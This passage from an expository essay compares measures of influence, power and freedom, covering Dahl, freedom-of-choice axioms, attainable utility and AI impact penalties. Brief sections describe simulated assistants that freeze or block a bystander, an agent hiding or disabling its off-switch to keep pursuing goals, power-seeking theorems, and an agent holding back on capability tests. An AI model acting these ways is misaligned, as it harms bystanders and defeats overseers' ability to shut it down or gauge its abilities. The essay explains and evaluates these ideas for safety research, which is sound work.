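Holding Ann's switch fixed reveals Ben's control when he tosses his own coin. When he copies her, fixing her switch also fixes his, so his flow drops to zero. Ann's flow with Ben's switch held fixed is 1 bit in both cases, even though both switches affect the light in the same way. Janzing and colleagues object to this asymmetry because the strength of a link should not depend on which cause copies the other. They also point out that the link from Ben's switch matters, since without it the light would sometimes come on. Their objection is persuasive if the aim is to measure what the wiring does, but a score of zero when Ben only copies Ann is easier to defend if the aim is to measure what he contributes of his own accord.

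To measure causal specificity, an experimenter would override Ben's habits and set his switch by a coin toss. The result is 1 bit in both cases if Ann's switch stays fixed. If her switch is left to vary, the result is zero when Ann and Ben both toss coins, the same as the flow.

Ben's score can also change when neither the wiring nor his behavior does. If Ann starts leaving her switch up nine times in ten while Ben keeps tossing his coin, his flow with her switch left alone rises from 0 to 0.53 bits, the same as for the noisy lamp, because his choice affects the odds more when Ann is more predictable. His link strength stays at 1 bit, while Ann's falls from 1 bit to 0.47 because she varies her switch less.

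Individual scores don't add up to a group score either. When Ann and Ben both toss coins, each link has a strength of 1 bit, but so do the two links together. With redundancy, the individual scores can instead add up to less than the group score. If three messengers carry the same yes-or-no order to someone who follows the majority, cutting any one link changes nothing, so each has a strength of zero, but cutting all three removes a full bit. An evaluator who scores team members one at a time could therefore conclude that none of them has any influence, even though together they determine the outcome.

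### Power over other people

Dahl wanted a definition of power for political science, where the thing an agent affects is usually another person. On his definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He turned this into a subtraction:

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after the President appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance otherwise, then M is 0.3. In another of Dahl's examples, a student has a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. Asking him politely makes no difference, so M is zero. Threatening to fail him raises the chance to 0.99, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead.

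Dahl avoided identifying power with causation because he thought it would bring philosophical trouble. But M is the average causal effect of A's action if the probabilities are interventional, and if they are only observed, the measure fails in the way his street-corner example suggests. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by their influence over the Senate between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what the senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl noticed that a senator who always guessed the majority's view and voted with it would rank at the top, even though the majority influenced the senator and the senator had no influence on the majority. He called this the problem of the chameleon.

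The subtraction also needs a baseline, which "does not do w" doesn't fully specify. When someone presses off-and-shut on the four-button panel, M for that outcome is 0 if the baseline is leaving the panel alone. If the baseline is pressing a button at random, the press raises the probability from 0.25 to 1, so M is 0.75.

Dahl's measure doesn't depend on how often A acts, but the information measures do. If the President makes the appeal in half of all cases, and nothing confounds the comparison, the flow from the appeal to the vote is about 0.09 bits. If he makes it in one case in twenty, the flow is about 0.02 bits. M is 0.3 in both cases, because each appeal works equally well. It therefore makes sense to use M to measure what an appeal would do, and the flow to measure how much of the variation in votes comes from appeals.

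Comparing the power of two people requires deciding which outcomes to count. Dahl imagines that he can get his son to take a bath and brush his teeth every evening, while a neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. Dahl controls two responses and the neighbour one, but he doesn't think this settles who has more power. He sees no single scale that would settle it, and leaves researchers to choose which responses are comparable based on the purpose of each study.

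Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compares Dahl's definition with four others and finds at least four distinct meanings among the five. One of the others, by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, imagines voters joining a coalition one at a time. A voter's power is the share of all possible orders in which their vote makes the coalition win. Suppose three voters decide by majority and none can influence how the others vote. Each has a third of the power by Shapley and Shubik's definition, but no power over the others by Dahl's. The results differ because Shapley and Shubik measure effects on the group's decision, while Dahl's definition, as applied here, measures effects on the other voters.

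### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, apply these ideas to AI assistants. An assistant might book every good meeting room for its user without noticing that colleagues can no longer hold meetings. The colleagues' goals are often unknown, so Yang and colleagues measure the loss of influence instead. They take the bystander's effective empowerment over the next H steps at each point in an episode, then add up the results with discounting. The loss is the total under a reference assistant minus the total under the trained one:

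D = J(reference) − J(trained)

If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

They tested this in a simulation called Disempower-Grid, where a user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander plan routes to their own goals, and whenever one of them reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere. Some assistants have bodies and can only push adjacent boxes, or push and pull them. Others have no body and can move any box, and the most capable can also freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues trained each kind of assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They generated 100 layouts for each kind, with H set to 3, and found that the assistant disempowered the bystander in these shares of layouts:

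| Assistant | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Pushes and pulls boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box, freezes bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the assistants that could move any box. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and under the empowerment objective the most capable one had the lowest rate of harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander. The empowerment calculation already assumes a bystander who wanders at random, so the assistant has less reason to freeze them. Assistants also got in the way by accident. One that couldn't pull boxes pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

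The rates count any positive loss, so they measure how often the bystander lost influence but not how much. In four of the eight conditions, most bystanders did at least as well with the trained assistant as with the reference one. The generator also started the user where boxes could trap it, which gave the assistant something to fix, so the layouts were not a neutral sample.

The baseline also affects the results. Yang and colleagues describe the reference policy as no assistance, but it is an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moves the box that blocks the way. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by chance. The loss would be zero if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

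The score also depends on the distribution from which actions are drawn. Under the policy it actually follows, a bystander heading straight for a known goal would score close to zero whatever the assistant did. The published estimation procedure instead makes everyone, including the assistant, move at random, and measures how much the bystander's first move reveals about which square it occupies three steps later. The score therefore depends on the situations the assistant creates, such as where it leaves the boxes, and not on how it would respond to the bystander's next move. An assistant that waited beside an open passage and blocked it whenever the bystander approached would lower the score only slightly until it blocked the way.

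As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 further layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant serving only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. With several bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each of them can do, which may be unrealistic. Someone would also have to decide how much weight to give each person's influence. Yang and colleagues used equal weights but say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

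## Option value and freedom of choice: counting and weighing options

A figure in bits does not measure what an agent's influence is worth. In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open while the future is uncertain. From about 1990, economists and philosophers also tried to measure how much freedom a set of options gives a person, regardless of how the person uses it.

### The cost of deciding too early

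The usual rule is to go ahead with a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year showed that this rule goes wrong when the project is irreversible and waiting would bring new information.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a two-period example. A project costs 1 and will turn out to be worth either 2 or 0, with equal odds. Building now has an expected value of −1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 0. Never building is also worth 0, so the usual rule gives no reason to prefer either. But someone who will learn the project's true value next year can wait and build only if it is worth 2, for a gain of 1. Waiting therefore has an expected value of ½, or 0.45 with a discount factor of 0.9. Economists define the *quasi-option value* as what waiting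 is worth to someone who will learn something in the meantime, minus what it is worth to someone who won't.

Waiting is not always right, though. If the good result is worth 4 instead of 2, building now has an expected value of 1. Waiting brings a gain of 3 half the time, a year late, which is worth 1.5 times the discount factor. So it pays to wait only if the discount factor is above two thirds. At 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35, of which 0.9 comes from simply building a year later and 0.45 from learning. (Finance has a different "option value", due to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which is the net gain over the best now-or-never decision. Here it is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35.)

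The four-button panel works the same way, since the agent can press only once. Suppose a guest will arrive tomorrow wanting one of the four combinations, each equally likely, and the agent scores 1 if the room matches the guest's wish and 0 otherwise. Pressing today succeeds one time in four, while waiting to ask the guest always succeeds, so the chance to learn is worth 0.75. If the guest cares only about the lamp, the chance to learn is worth 0.5. If the agent already knows what the guest wants, it is worth nothing. The agent's empowerment before the press is 2 bits in all three cases.

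Option value also correctly assigns no value to the prisoner's choice among eight equally grim cells, because nothing the prisoner could learn would make one cell better than another. But calculating option value, unlike calculating empowerment, requires someone to specify what might turn out to matter, how likely each possibility is, and how much is at stake.

### Reading future tastes off a menu

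An observer can also infer, from the options an agent likes to keep open, the uncertainty that would explain that preference. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a menu now and a dish from it later. A person who knows they will want fish gains nothing from having steak on the menu too. Someone who strictly prefers a menu with both dishes to a menu with either one alone is behaving as if they don't know which they will want.

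Kreps assumes that the person can rank all possible menus consistently, and adds two axioms. First, a menu is never worse than a shorter menu made up of some of its dishes. Second, if adding steak to a menu makes no difference, adding it still makes no difference after other dishes have joined that menu. The idea behind the second axiom is that steak is useless only if, whatever mood the person turns out to be in, the menu already has something at least as good. With a finite number of dishes, every ranking that satisfies these conditions fits the formula

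V(menu) = Σₛ max U(b, s)

where s runs over a set of possible future moods, U(b, s) is how much the person would like dish b in mood s, and the maximum is over the dishes on the menu. It is as if the person will discover their mood, pick the best dish available, and value the menu by adding up the results across moods. (Averaging attainable utility over reward functions has the same form.)

The theorem guarantees that some set of moods fits the ranking, but many different sets may fit it equally well. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, show this with a person who chooses among menus of up to three dishes and simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Two sets of moods that would explain this are:

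| Mood | Fish | Steak | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, mood 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First set, mood 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First set, mood 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second set, mood 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second set, mood 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second set, mood 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the first set of moods, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3. With the second, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both sets rank the menus the same way, yet they share no mood, because every mood in the first leaves the person indifferent between two of the dishes and no mood in the second does. So nobody can tell from the ranking which tastes the person expects to have or how likely each one is.

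Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose the menu offers fish, or a coin toss between steak and pasta, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between fish and steak. With the first set of moods, the new toss is useless, because the existing items are always at least as good. With the second set, it helps in mood 2, where it is worth 1.5 and the existing items are worth 1 each. So whether the person values the new toss shows which set is wrong. If the person will judge lotteries by their expected value to them, only one set of moods fits enough such comparisons. The main condition on today's choices is that the person doesn't care whether they may also toss coins between items on the menu.

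Dekel and colleagues can also drop the assumption that longer menus are never worse, which allows for a dieter who prefers a menu without cake. Because only one set of moods now fits the person's preferences, its size can measure how uncertain the person is about their future mood. Without the restriction to expected value, other sets fit again, though for a wide class of preferences theirs is the smallest.

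### Why three reasonable axioms lead to counting

The person who likes longer menus is behaving as though the number of options were all that mattered. This sounds crude, but Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived it from three axioms that each look harmless. They rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice each set offers:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations.* Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
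- *Strict monotonicity.* Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Suppose that a, b, c and d are options. The argument goes as follows:

1. By the first axiom, {a} and {c} tie.
2. Add b to both. By independence, {a, b} and {c, b} also tie. The same works for any further options, so swapping one option for another never changes how much freedom a set offers.
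3. A series of swaps can turn any set into any other set of the same size. For example, {a, b} becomes {c, b} and then {c, d}. If the ranking is transitive, all sets of the same size tie.
4. By the second axiom, {a, b} beats {a}. Adding further options to both sides preserves this, so any set improves when it gains an option. Since sets of the same size tie, a larger set always beats a smaller one.

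The panel with four buttons therefore offers more freedom than a panel that only switches a lamp on and off, which in turn offers more than a dead panel. Empowerment gives the same order. The methods differ on the noisy lamp. The axioms do not account for chance, so its two buttons count as two options, the same as on a reliable lamp.

### Red cars, blue cars and trains

Pattanaik and Xu themselves noticed a problem with counting. A choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red car, but both sets contain two options. The independence axiom is at fault. By the first axiom, a blue car alone offers as much freedom as a train alone. Independence implies that they remain tied when we add a red car to each, so a blue car and a red car offer as much freedom as a train and a red car.

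Strict monotonicity plays no part in this, and the first axiom is hard to give up. Nicolas Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, thinks that anyone who denies it seriously undermines their own theory. That leaves independence as the axiom to question. It assumes that a new option adds the same value whatever is already in the set, but a red car adds much less for someone who already has a blue one.

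Empowerment has the same weakness. Suppose the panel gains a fifth button that opens the door and turns the lamp on with a slightly warmer light. An exact duplicate of an existing button would add nothing, but if the agent's sensor can detect the warmer light, this button raises the agent's empowerment from 2 bits to 2.32, as much as a button that did something new and useful.

The natural reply is to measure how varied the options are. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) proposes comparing sets of options by the range they cover, which requires a rule for cases where one set has more options but a narrower range. Another idea is to compare two possible additions to a set by how much each differs from the most similar option already there. Cote reports that Martin van Hees found this method, though intuitive, can be impossible to follow consistently once there are four options.

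Ranking sets by an added option's distance from the nearest existing option leads to a contradiction, even with only four options at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. If we start from {0, 2}, options 1 and 3 are both at a distance of 1, so {0, 1, 2} ties with {0, 2, 3}. If we start from {0, 3}, options 1 and 2 are both at a distance of 1, so {0, 1, 3} ties with {0, 2, 3}. By transitivity, {0, 1, 2} should tie with {0, 1, 3}. But if we start from {0, 1}, option 3 is at a distance of 2 and option 2 is at a distance of 1, so {0, 1, 3} should rank higher than {0, 1, 2}.

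Even with a consistent measure of variety, someone has to decide which differences matter. Michael Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, discusses Lawrence Crocker's example, in which someone free to be a baseball pitcher or a poet is freer than someone free to be a pitcher or a shortstop. This seems obvious because people sort careers by what the work involves. If they sorted careers by first letter instead, pitcher and shortstop would be the more varied pair.

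### Counting only the options worth having

Another way to deal with useless additions is to leave them out of the count. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of adding a second car that is much like the one already on offer but has a defective gearbox. A person could reasonably say that the second car adds nothing to their opportunities.

Someone then has to decide whose preferences determine which options are worthwhile. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who can become a doctor or a farmer and would rather be a doctor. A new government closes the medical schools, and Bob talks himself into preferring farming. Suppose a ranking counts how many of Bob's favourite options are available. The ban lowers his score from one to zero under his old preferences but leaves it at one under his new ones, so he appears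 to have lost nothing if the ranking uses his preferences at the time. Several economists have replaced a person's actual preferences with those that a reasonable person might have, but they don't agree on what counts as reasonable. Costella prefers to use Bob's own preferences to work out how much an option adds to his ability to express himself, including by turning it down.

Johan Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that the whole project of valuing freedom of choice for its own sake leads to a contradiction. His conditions can be tried on someone who may be able to buy insurance, skip it, or get it free:

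1. Rational people can disagree about whether to buy insurance or skip it, so {buy, skip} offers better freedom of choice than {buy}.
2. Extra options never make freedom of choice worse, so {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}.
3. No rational person would buy or skip insurance they could have free, so those two options add nothing, and {free} is at least as good as {buy, skip, free}.
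4. It follows that {free} offers better freedom of choice than {buy}. But neither set offers any choice at all, so neither can be better in this respect.

Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice is valuable only for what it leads to. Anyone who already holds this view faces no paradox. Kreps's formula ranks {free} above {buy} because free insurance is better than insurance that costs money. The contradiction arises only for someone who wants to weigh options by their quality but also holds that all situations without a choice are equal.

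### Carter's case for freedom as such

Some philosophers, including Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka, doubt that anyone needs a measure of overall freedom. They argue that only particular freedoms matter, such as freedom of speech or conscience. Ian Carter, whose 1999 book on measuring freedom Cote examines in detail, replies that freedom also has *non-specific* value, beyond the value of being free to do particular things.

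Carter gives four arguments for valuing freedom. A prisoner who is suddenly released is overjoyed, even with no particular activity in mind. People don't know what they will want later, so freedom is useful in the way money is useful to someone who hasn't decided what to buy. A liberal state that stays neutral between ways of life can't choose which freedoms are valuable for its citizens. And people can lead lives of their own making only if they have other lives to turn down. The argument about future wants is an option-value argument, and it gives no reason to value freedom apart from what it might one day be used for. The last argument, from autonomy, does give such a reason, since on that view rejecting an option is part of what makes a life one's own, even if nobody would ever have taken the option.

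If freedom as such has value, it would help to know how much people have. Carter starts from a formula by Hillel Steiner, F / (F + U), where F is the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from doing and U is the number that somebody prevents. It is hard to say what counts as one action. A driver who puts an arm out of the window also extends the arm, signals a turn, and perhaps annoys a passenger. If every description counts as a separate action, the list may be endless.

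Carter follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in treating all these as descriptions of one action, a single movement of the driver's body. He weights each movement by how much space and time its foreseeable consequences take up, so clapping one's hands counts for more on a mountainside where the noise will start an avalanche. He divides space and time into a grid of small cells to keep the number of possible movements finite. When two movements would have the same consequences, such as firing a gun with the left or the right hand, he counts the shared consequences only once.

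The rule against double counting is also meant to deal with near-duplicates. A second brand of washing powder adds little freedom because its effects, mainly clean clothes, overlap with those of the first. But physical overlap is a poor guide to similarity. Cote points out that eating in two pizzerias at opposite ends of a town involves different rooms, chairs and cutlery, while eating in neighbouring Thai and Korean restaurants may involve more physical overlap. Someone sitting at a computer can play chess, watch a film or mark essays with almost the same bodily movements. Garnett adds that a list of fifty different wines offers far more variety than a list of fifty merlots, though the physical effects of drinking them are much the same.

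Steiner's formula can rate two people as equally free even when one can do far more than the other. If Ann can do four things, Ben can do forty, and nobody prevents either of them from doing anything, Ann scores 4/4 = 1 and Ben scores 40/40 = 1. Cote shows that other formulas, such as F / (1 + U), also make freedom grow with the number of things a person can do (F) and shrink with the number that others prevent (U). This one gives Ann 4 and Ben 40. So even if everyone agrees on how to count actions, Carter needs further arguments to reach a particular number.

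Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, suggests that Pattanaik and Xu's axioms cause trouble partly because economists confuse freedom with freedom of choice. Someone who can do only one thing has no freedom of choice, but may still be free to do that thing. The distinction is useful because it allows the first axiom to be true of freedom of choice and false of freedom, though it doesn't settle what counts as one thing.

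### Can anyone count options neutrally?

Robert Sugden (2003), in *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, argues that no answer to that question could be neutral. Like John Stuart Mill, he values opportunity partly because it lets people develop in original ways that nobody has foreseen. But anyone who measures opportunity has to divide up the possible options, and can do so sensibly only by assuming what people might normally want. He concludes that measures of opportunity are necessarily "biased against individuality and originality".

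The objection also applies to Carter's physical grid. Sugden accepts that the grid measures change coherently, but only as physics describes change, where the world changes to the extent that objects move. A biologist or an artist would describe the same events differently. A measure based on movement would give a lot of weight to the panel's door, because it swings through the room, and very little to a lamp that someone needs for reading.

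Carter replies that Sugden confuses relying on values with ranking ways of life. Carter's measure relies on Mill's concern for autonomy and progress, but using it doesn't imply that any one way of life is better than another. Garnett thinks this reply misses the strongest version of Sugden's argument. Sugden can accept that a measure must rest on values and still argue that these particular values call for a measure that favours no possible way of life, including ones nobody has thought of, and that no measure can do this.

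Garnett still thinks Sugden is wrong, because someone who values opportunity must have some idea of what they value, and their reasons for valuing it can help them choose between measures. On this view, the argument is over which measure is best, and a measure can exist even if not everyone accepts it. In *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, Sugden (2010) instead proposes an idea of opportunity that doesn't require anyone to list a person's options.

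Garnett's own proposal combines the value of particular freedoms, the variety of the options, and their number. Variety matters because a state that allows only heterosexual marriage doesn't make its citizens much freer by offering the licence in many fonts. The number of options also matters because any judgement of variety reflects somebody's interests, and giving some weight to a plain count guards against relying on the wrong interests. The weights depend on how strongly one believes that the state should stay neutral.

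This hedge seems a sensible way to handle disagreement about variety, but it is weaker than it looks, because the fonts add to the number of options only if someone has decided to treat licences in different fonts as different options. Garnett relies on something like Carter's grid to make that decision without taking sides, but Sugden disputes the grid itself. Garnett's reply defeats Sugden's conclusion that measurement is impossible, but not the narrower point from which he draws it, that every count reflects a way of dividing up the options.

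### From axioms to mutual information

All these rankings assume that a person faces a definite set of options, but what one person can do often depends on what others do. *Measuring Freedom in Games* (Hendrik Rommeswinkel, 2021) uses the example of the buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. The law did not require passengers to give up their seats to others, but drivers often made black passengers do so and had those who refused arrested. Rosa Parks could physically either yield or refuse, but counting these as two options would badly misdescribe how free she was.

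Rommeswinkel therefore ranks what he calls *processes*. A process consists of the rules of an interaction, together with how likely each person is to adopt each strategy. The person doing the ranking is a policy maker who doesn't know who will occupy which role. There are six axioms:

- The policy maker can rank all processes consistently.
- Small changes in how people behave don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
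- Only the links between strategies and outcomes matter, so an action that nobody ever takes makes no difference.
- Where chance alone decides what happens, the policy maker follows the standard rules for ranking lotteries.
- The value of leaving one choice to a person instead of to chance doesn't depend on the other choices being made.
- Improving one part of a process improves the whole, provided that the outcomes of that part don't occur elsewhere in it.

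The proviso in the last axiom deals with exact duplicates. Suppose a passenger can sit or stand, and the policy maker considers both equally good. Replacing "sit" with "stand" would leave standing as the only option, even though the replacement looks harmless.

Given these axioms, and enough outcomes that the policy maker treats as different, Rommeswinkel proves that the value of a process for each role must take the form

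expected value of the outcomes + d × I(strategy; outcome)

where the policy maker sets the values of the outcomes, and d is the weight given to freedom. The total adds this up over all the roles. The second term is mutual information, so axioms about freedom lead to the same kind of quantity as effective empowerment, based on the strategies people actually adopt.

Counting options is a special case of measuring freedom by mutual information. If people fully control their outcomes, the mutual information equals the entropy of those outcomes, which the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed as a measure of freedom in 1996. If every available outcome is also equally common, the entropy is the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it gives the same ranking as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule.

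Suppose that half the passengers on the bus are black. If everyone can sit or stand as they please, and half of each race chooses to sit, the passenger's role has 1 bit of freedom. Now suppose that white passengers still choose this way but every black passenger gives up the seat. The policy maker doesn't know which race the passenger will be, so a strategy has to cover both cases. Someone who plans to sit if they can will succeed only half the time, and the role's freedom falls to 0.31 bits. It would be zero if all white passengers sat and all black passengers stood, because the passengers' positions would then depend only on their race and not on anything they chose.

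Measuring freedom by actual behaviour also gives some odd results. If everyone on a perfectly fair bus prefers to sit, the passenger's role has no freedom by this measure. When very few black passengers refuse to move, the measure rises if a few more refuse and go to jail, because passengers' actions then make more difference to what happens to them. Rommeswinkel counts the badness of jail in the other term of the formula, so a policy maker should not read the freedom term on its own.

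The policy maker must also decide beforehand which outcomes count as different for each person. Rommeswinkel, citing Sugden, regards this as an ethical decision. Someone who thinks a delay is trivial may treat walking to work straight away and walking after a bus has driven past as the same outcome. The choice also affects tax policy. In Rommeswinkel's model of an economy, people's freedom can concern how much they consume, how much they work, or the combination of the two, and each gives a government a different objective when deciding how steeply to tax higher incomes.

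## Attainable utility: how well an agent could do across many goals

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, score an agent's situation much as Kreps's formula scores a menu. Reward functions take the place of moods, and policies take the place of dishes.

The *attainable utility* of a state s for a reward function R is the best expected total the agent could collect from there:

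V(s) = max E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the current state s, the later s's are the states that follow, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over all policies. Take the four-button panel with γ = 0.9. Someone who wants light gets 0 at this step because the lamp is off, but can press a button and get 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9. Someone who wants privacy already has the door shut and can get 1 at every step, including this one, for a total of 10. If somebody cuts the wires, the attainable utility for light falls to 0 and the one for privacy stays at 10. Because of the maximum, attainable utility measures the agent's position rather than its competence, so a person who can't read the button labels has the same attainable utilities.

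### Averaging over goals

An agent's *goal-averaged power* is its attainable utility averaged over a distribution of reward functions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* writes it as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where the average E runs over reward functions R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't do anything about that reward. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), or 9 when γ is 0.9. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns their weighted sum into a weighted average. Without this step, the figure would grow without limit as γ approached 1. With it, POWER stays on the same scale as the rewards themselves.

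Suppose every outcome gets its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent must press a button now. If there are n possible outcomes, all permanent, the agent picks the one with the highest reward. The chance that all n rewards fall below x is xⁿ, so the highest is n/(n + 1) on average. An agent at the four-button panel therefore scores 4/5. If the rewards depend only on the lamp's two states, it scores 2/3. At the noisy lamp, the agent gets its preferred state nine times in ten and the other state otherwise, so it scores 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63.

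| Situation | Goal-averaged power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, lamp and door | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| Four buttons, lamp only | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Noisy lamp | 0.63 | 0.53 bits |
| Dead panel | 0.50 | 0 bits |

The order is the same, but extra outcomes soon add little to goal-averaged power. A second outcome adds 0.17 and a fifth adds 0.03. The fifth button, with the slightly warmer light, also adds 0.03 if its reward is independent of the others. If the two kinds of light are instead given nearly the same reward under every goal, the button adds almost nothing. This handles near-duplicates more neatly than counting does, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are alike.

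Goal-averaged power also counts the rewards an agent collects along the way. The weekend traveller's two-step empowerment was 1 bit whether or not Saturday's town fixed Sunday's. With independent rewards for the four towns and no discounting, the traveller's average reward is 0.62 a day if Saturday's choice fixes Sunday's and 0.67 if the choices are free. An outcome also adds less power if it doesn't last. Suppose someone can stay at home indefinitely or visit a hotel that sends every guest home after one night. When the hotel is better, they can spend only every other night there. With γ = 0.9, their power at home is 0.59, compared with 0.67 if they could stay in either place indefinitely.

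A patient agent's power barely changes when it makes a move it can easily undo. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards run from 0 to 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ.

The scores depend heavily on the distribution of goals. If the only goal is for the room to be dark and private, the dead panel scores 1, the highest possible score. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* makes the same point with a distribution that contains only the goal of being shut down, which gives the shutdown state the most power. The paper's theorems about power-seeking therefore compare many distributions instead of relying on one.

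### The list of scores and the reachable set

The average discards information that the separate scores contain. An August 2026 post, *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, starts from Roy Fox's proposal to describe an agent's capability by the set of probability distributions over courses of events that it can bring about. This is the reachable set, with whole histories as the outcomes. The set is convex if the agent can mix its policies at random, and closed if it can also achieve the limit of any series of achievable distributions. For a utility function u over outcomes x, the agent's best score is

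h(u) = max Σ p(x) u(x)

where the maximum runs over the distributions p in the reachable set. Anyone who knows the set can calculate h. The reverse also holds: a distribution p belongs to the set exactly when Σ p(x) u(x) ≤ h(u) for every u. The list of best scores for all goals and the reachable set therefore determine each other. In mathematics, this relation is an instance of the Legendre–Fenchel transform.

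Two goals are enough to find the reachable set for the noisy lamp. Suppose the first goal scores lit as 1 and dark as 0. If the agent's best score is 0.9, the lamp can be lit with probability at most 0.9. The second goal swaps the values. If the best score is again 0.9, the lamp can be dark with probability at most 0.9, so it must be lit with probability at least 0.1. The ends of the reachable set are therefore lit probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

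Now suppose that On always works and Off works eight times in ten. The agent can then light the lamp with any probability from 0.2 to 1. It scores 1 if it wants light and 0.8 if it wants darkness, but its goal-averaged power is 0.63, the same as with the original noisy lamp. With two outcomes and uniform rewards, the average depends only on the length of the reachable set, not its position, and the length is 0.8 for both lamps. Empowerment is 0.62 bits for this lamp and 0.53 for the original, but it doesn't show which lamp is better for someone who needs light to read.

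An evaluator can test only finitely many goals. Each best score rules out some distributions, and the remaining region contains the reachable set but may be larger. For a known environment with finitely many states and actions, a finite number of well-chosen tests can recover the reachable set exactly. This reasoning assumes that the scores are the agent's best. If an agent holds back on a test, the evaluator will rule out distributions the agent can reach.

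### Penalising changes in attainable utility

Attainable utility can also guide an agent's behaviour. Designers may leave something important out of a reward function and correct it later, but a correction is no use if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose that the agent should preserve its ability to pursue many other goals, in the hope of preserving its ability to pursue the right one. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, works as follows:

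1. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which needn't include the correct one.
2. For each auxiliary goal, the agent works out Qᵢ(s, a), the best total it could collect if it took action a now and then did its best for that goal.
3. It compares this with Qᵢ(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing for one step.
4. It subtracts a penalty from its main reward:

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

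The division makes the size of the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

At the four-button panel, let the auxiliary goals be light and privacy, and suppose the agent may wait before pressing. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives these values:

| Action | Attainable for light | Attainable for privacy | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
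| Do nothing | 8.1 | 10 | 0 |
| On and shut | 9 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Off and shut | 0 | 10 | 0.45 |
| On and open | 9 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Off and open | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |

If the agent's main task is to light the room, it will choose on-and-shut over on-and-open, even though the main reward doesn't depend on the door. Pressing off-and-shut leaves the room as it was but carries a large penalty, because it uses up the only chance to turn on the lamp.

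Turning on the lamp also carries a small penalty, because it makes light *more* attainable. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so one that expects its operators to switch it off can raise its attainable utility for nearly every goal by hiding or disabling the switch. A penalty on losses alone would allow this. However, penalising gains also gives the agent less reason to make improvements that people would welcome.

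### Compared with what?

The penalty depends on its baseline. Turner and colleagues compare three baselines, and each involves a different assumption about how the world comes to suit the correct goal.

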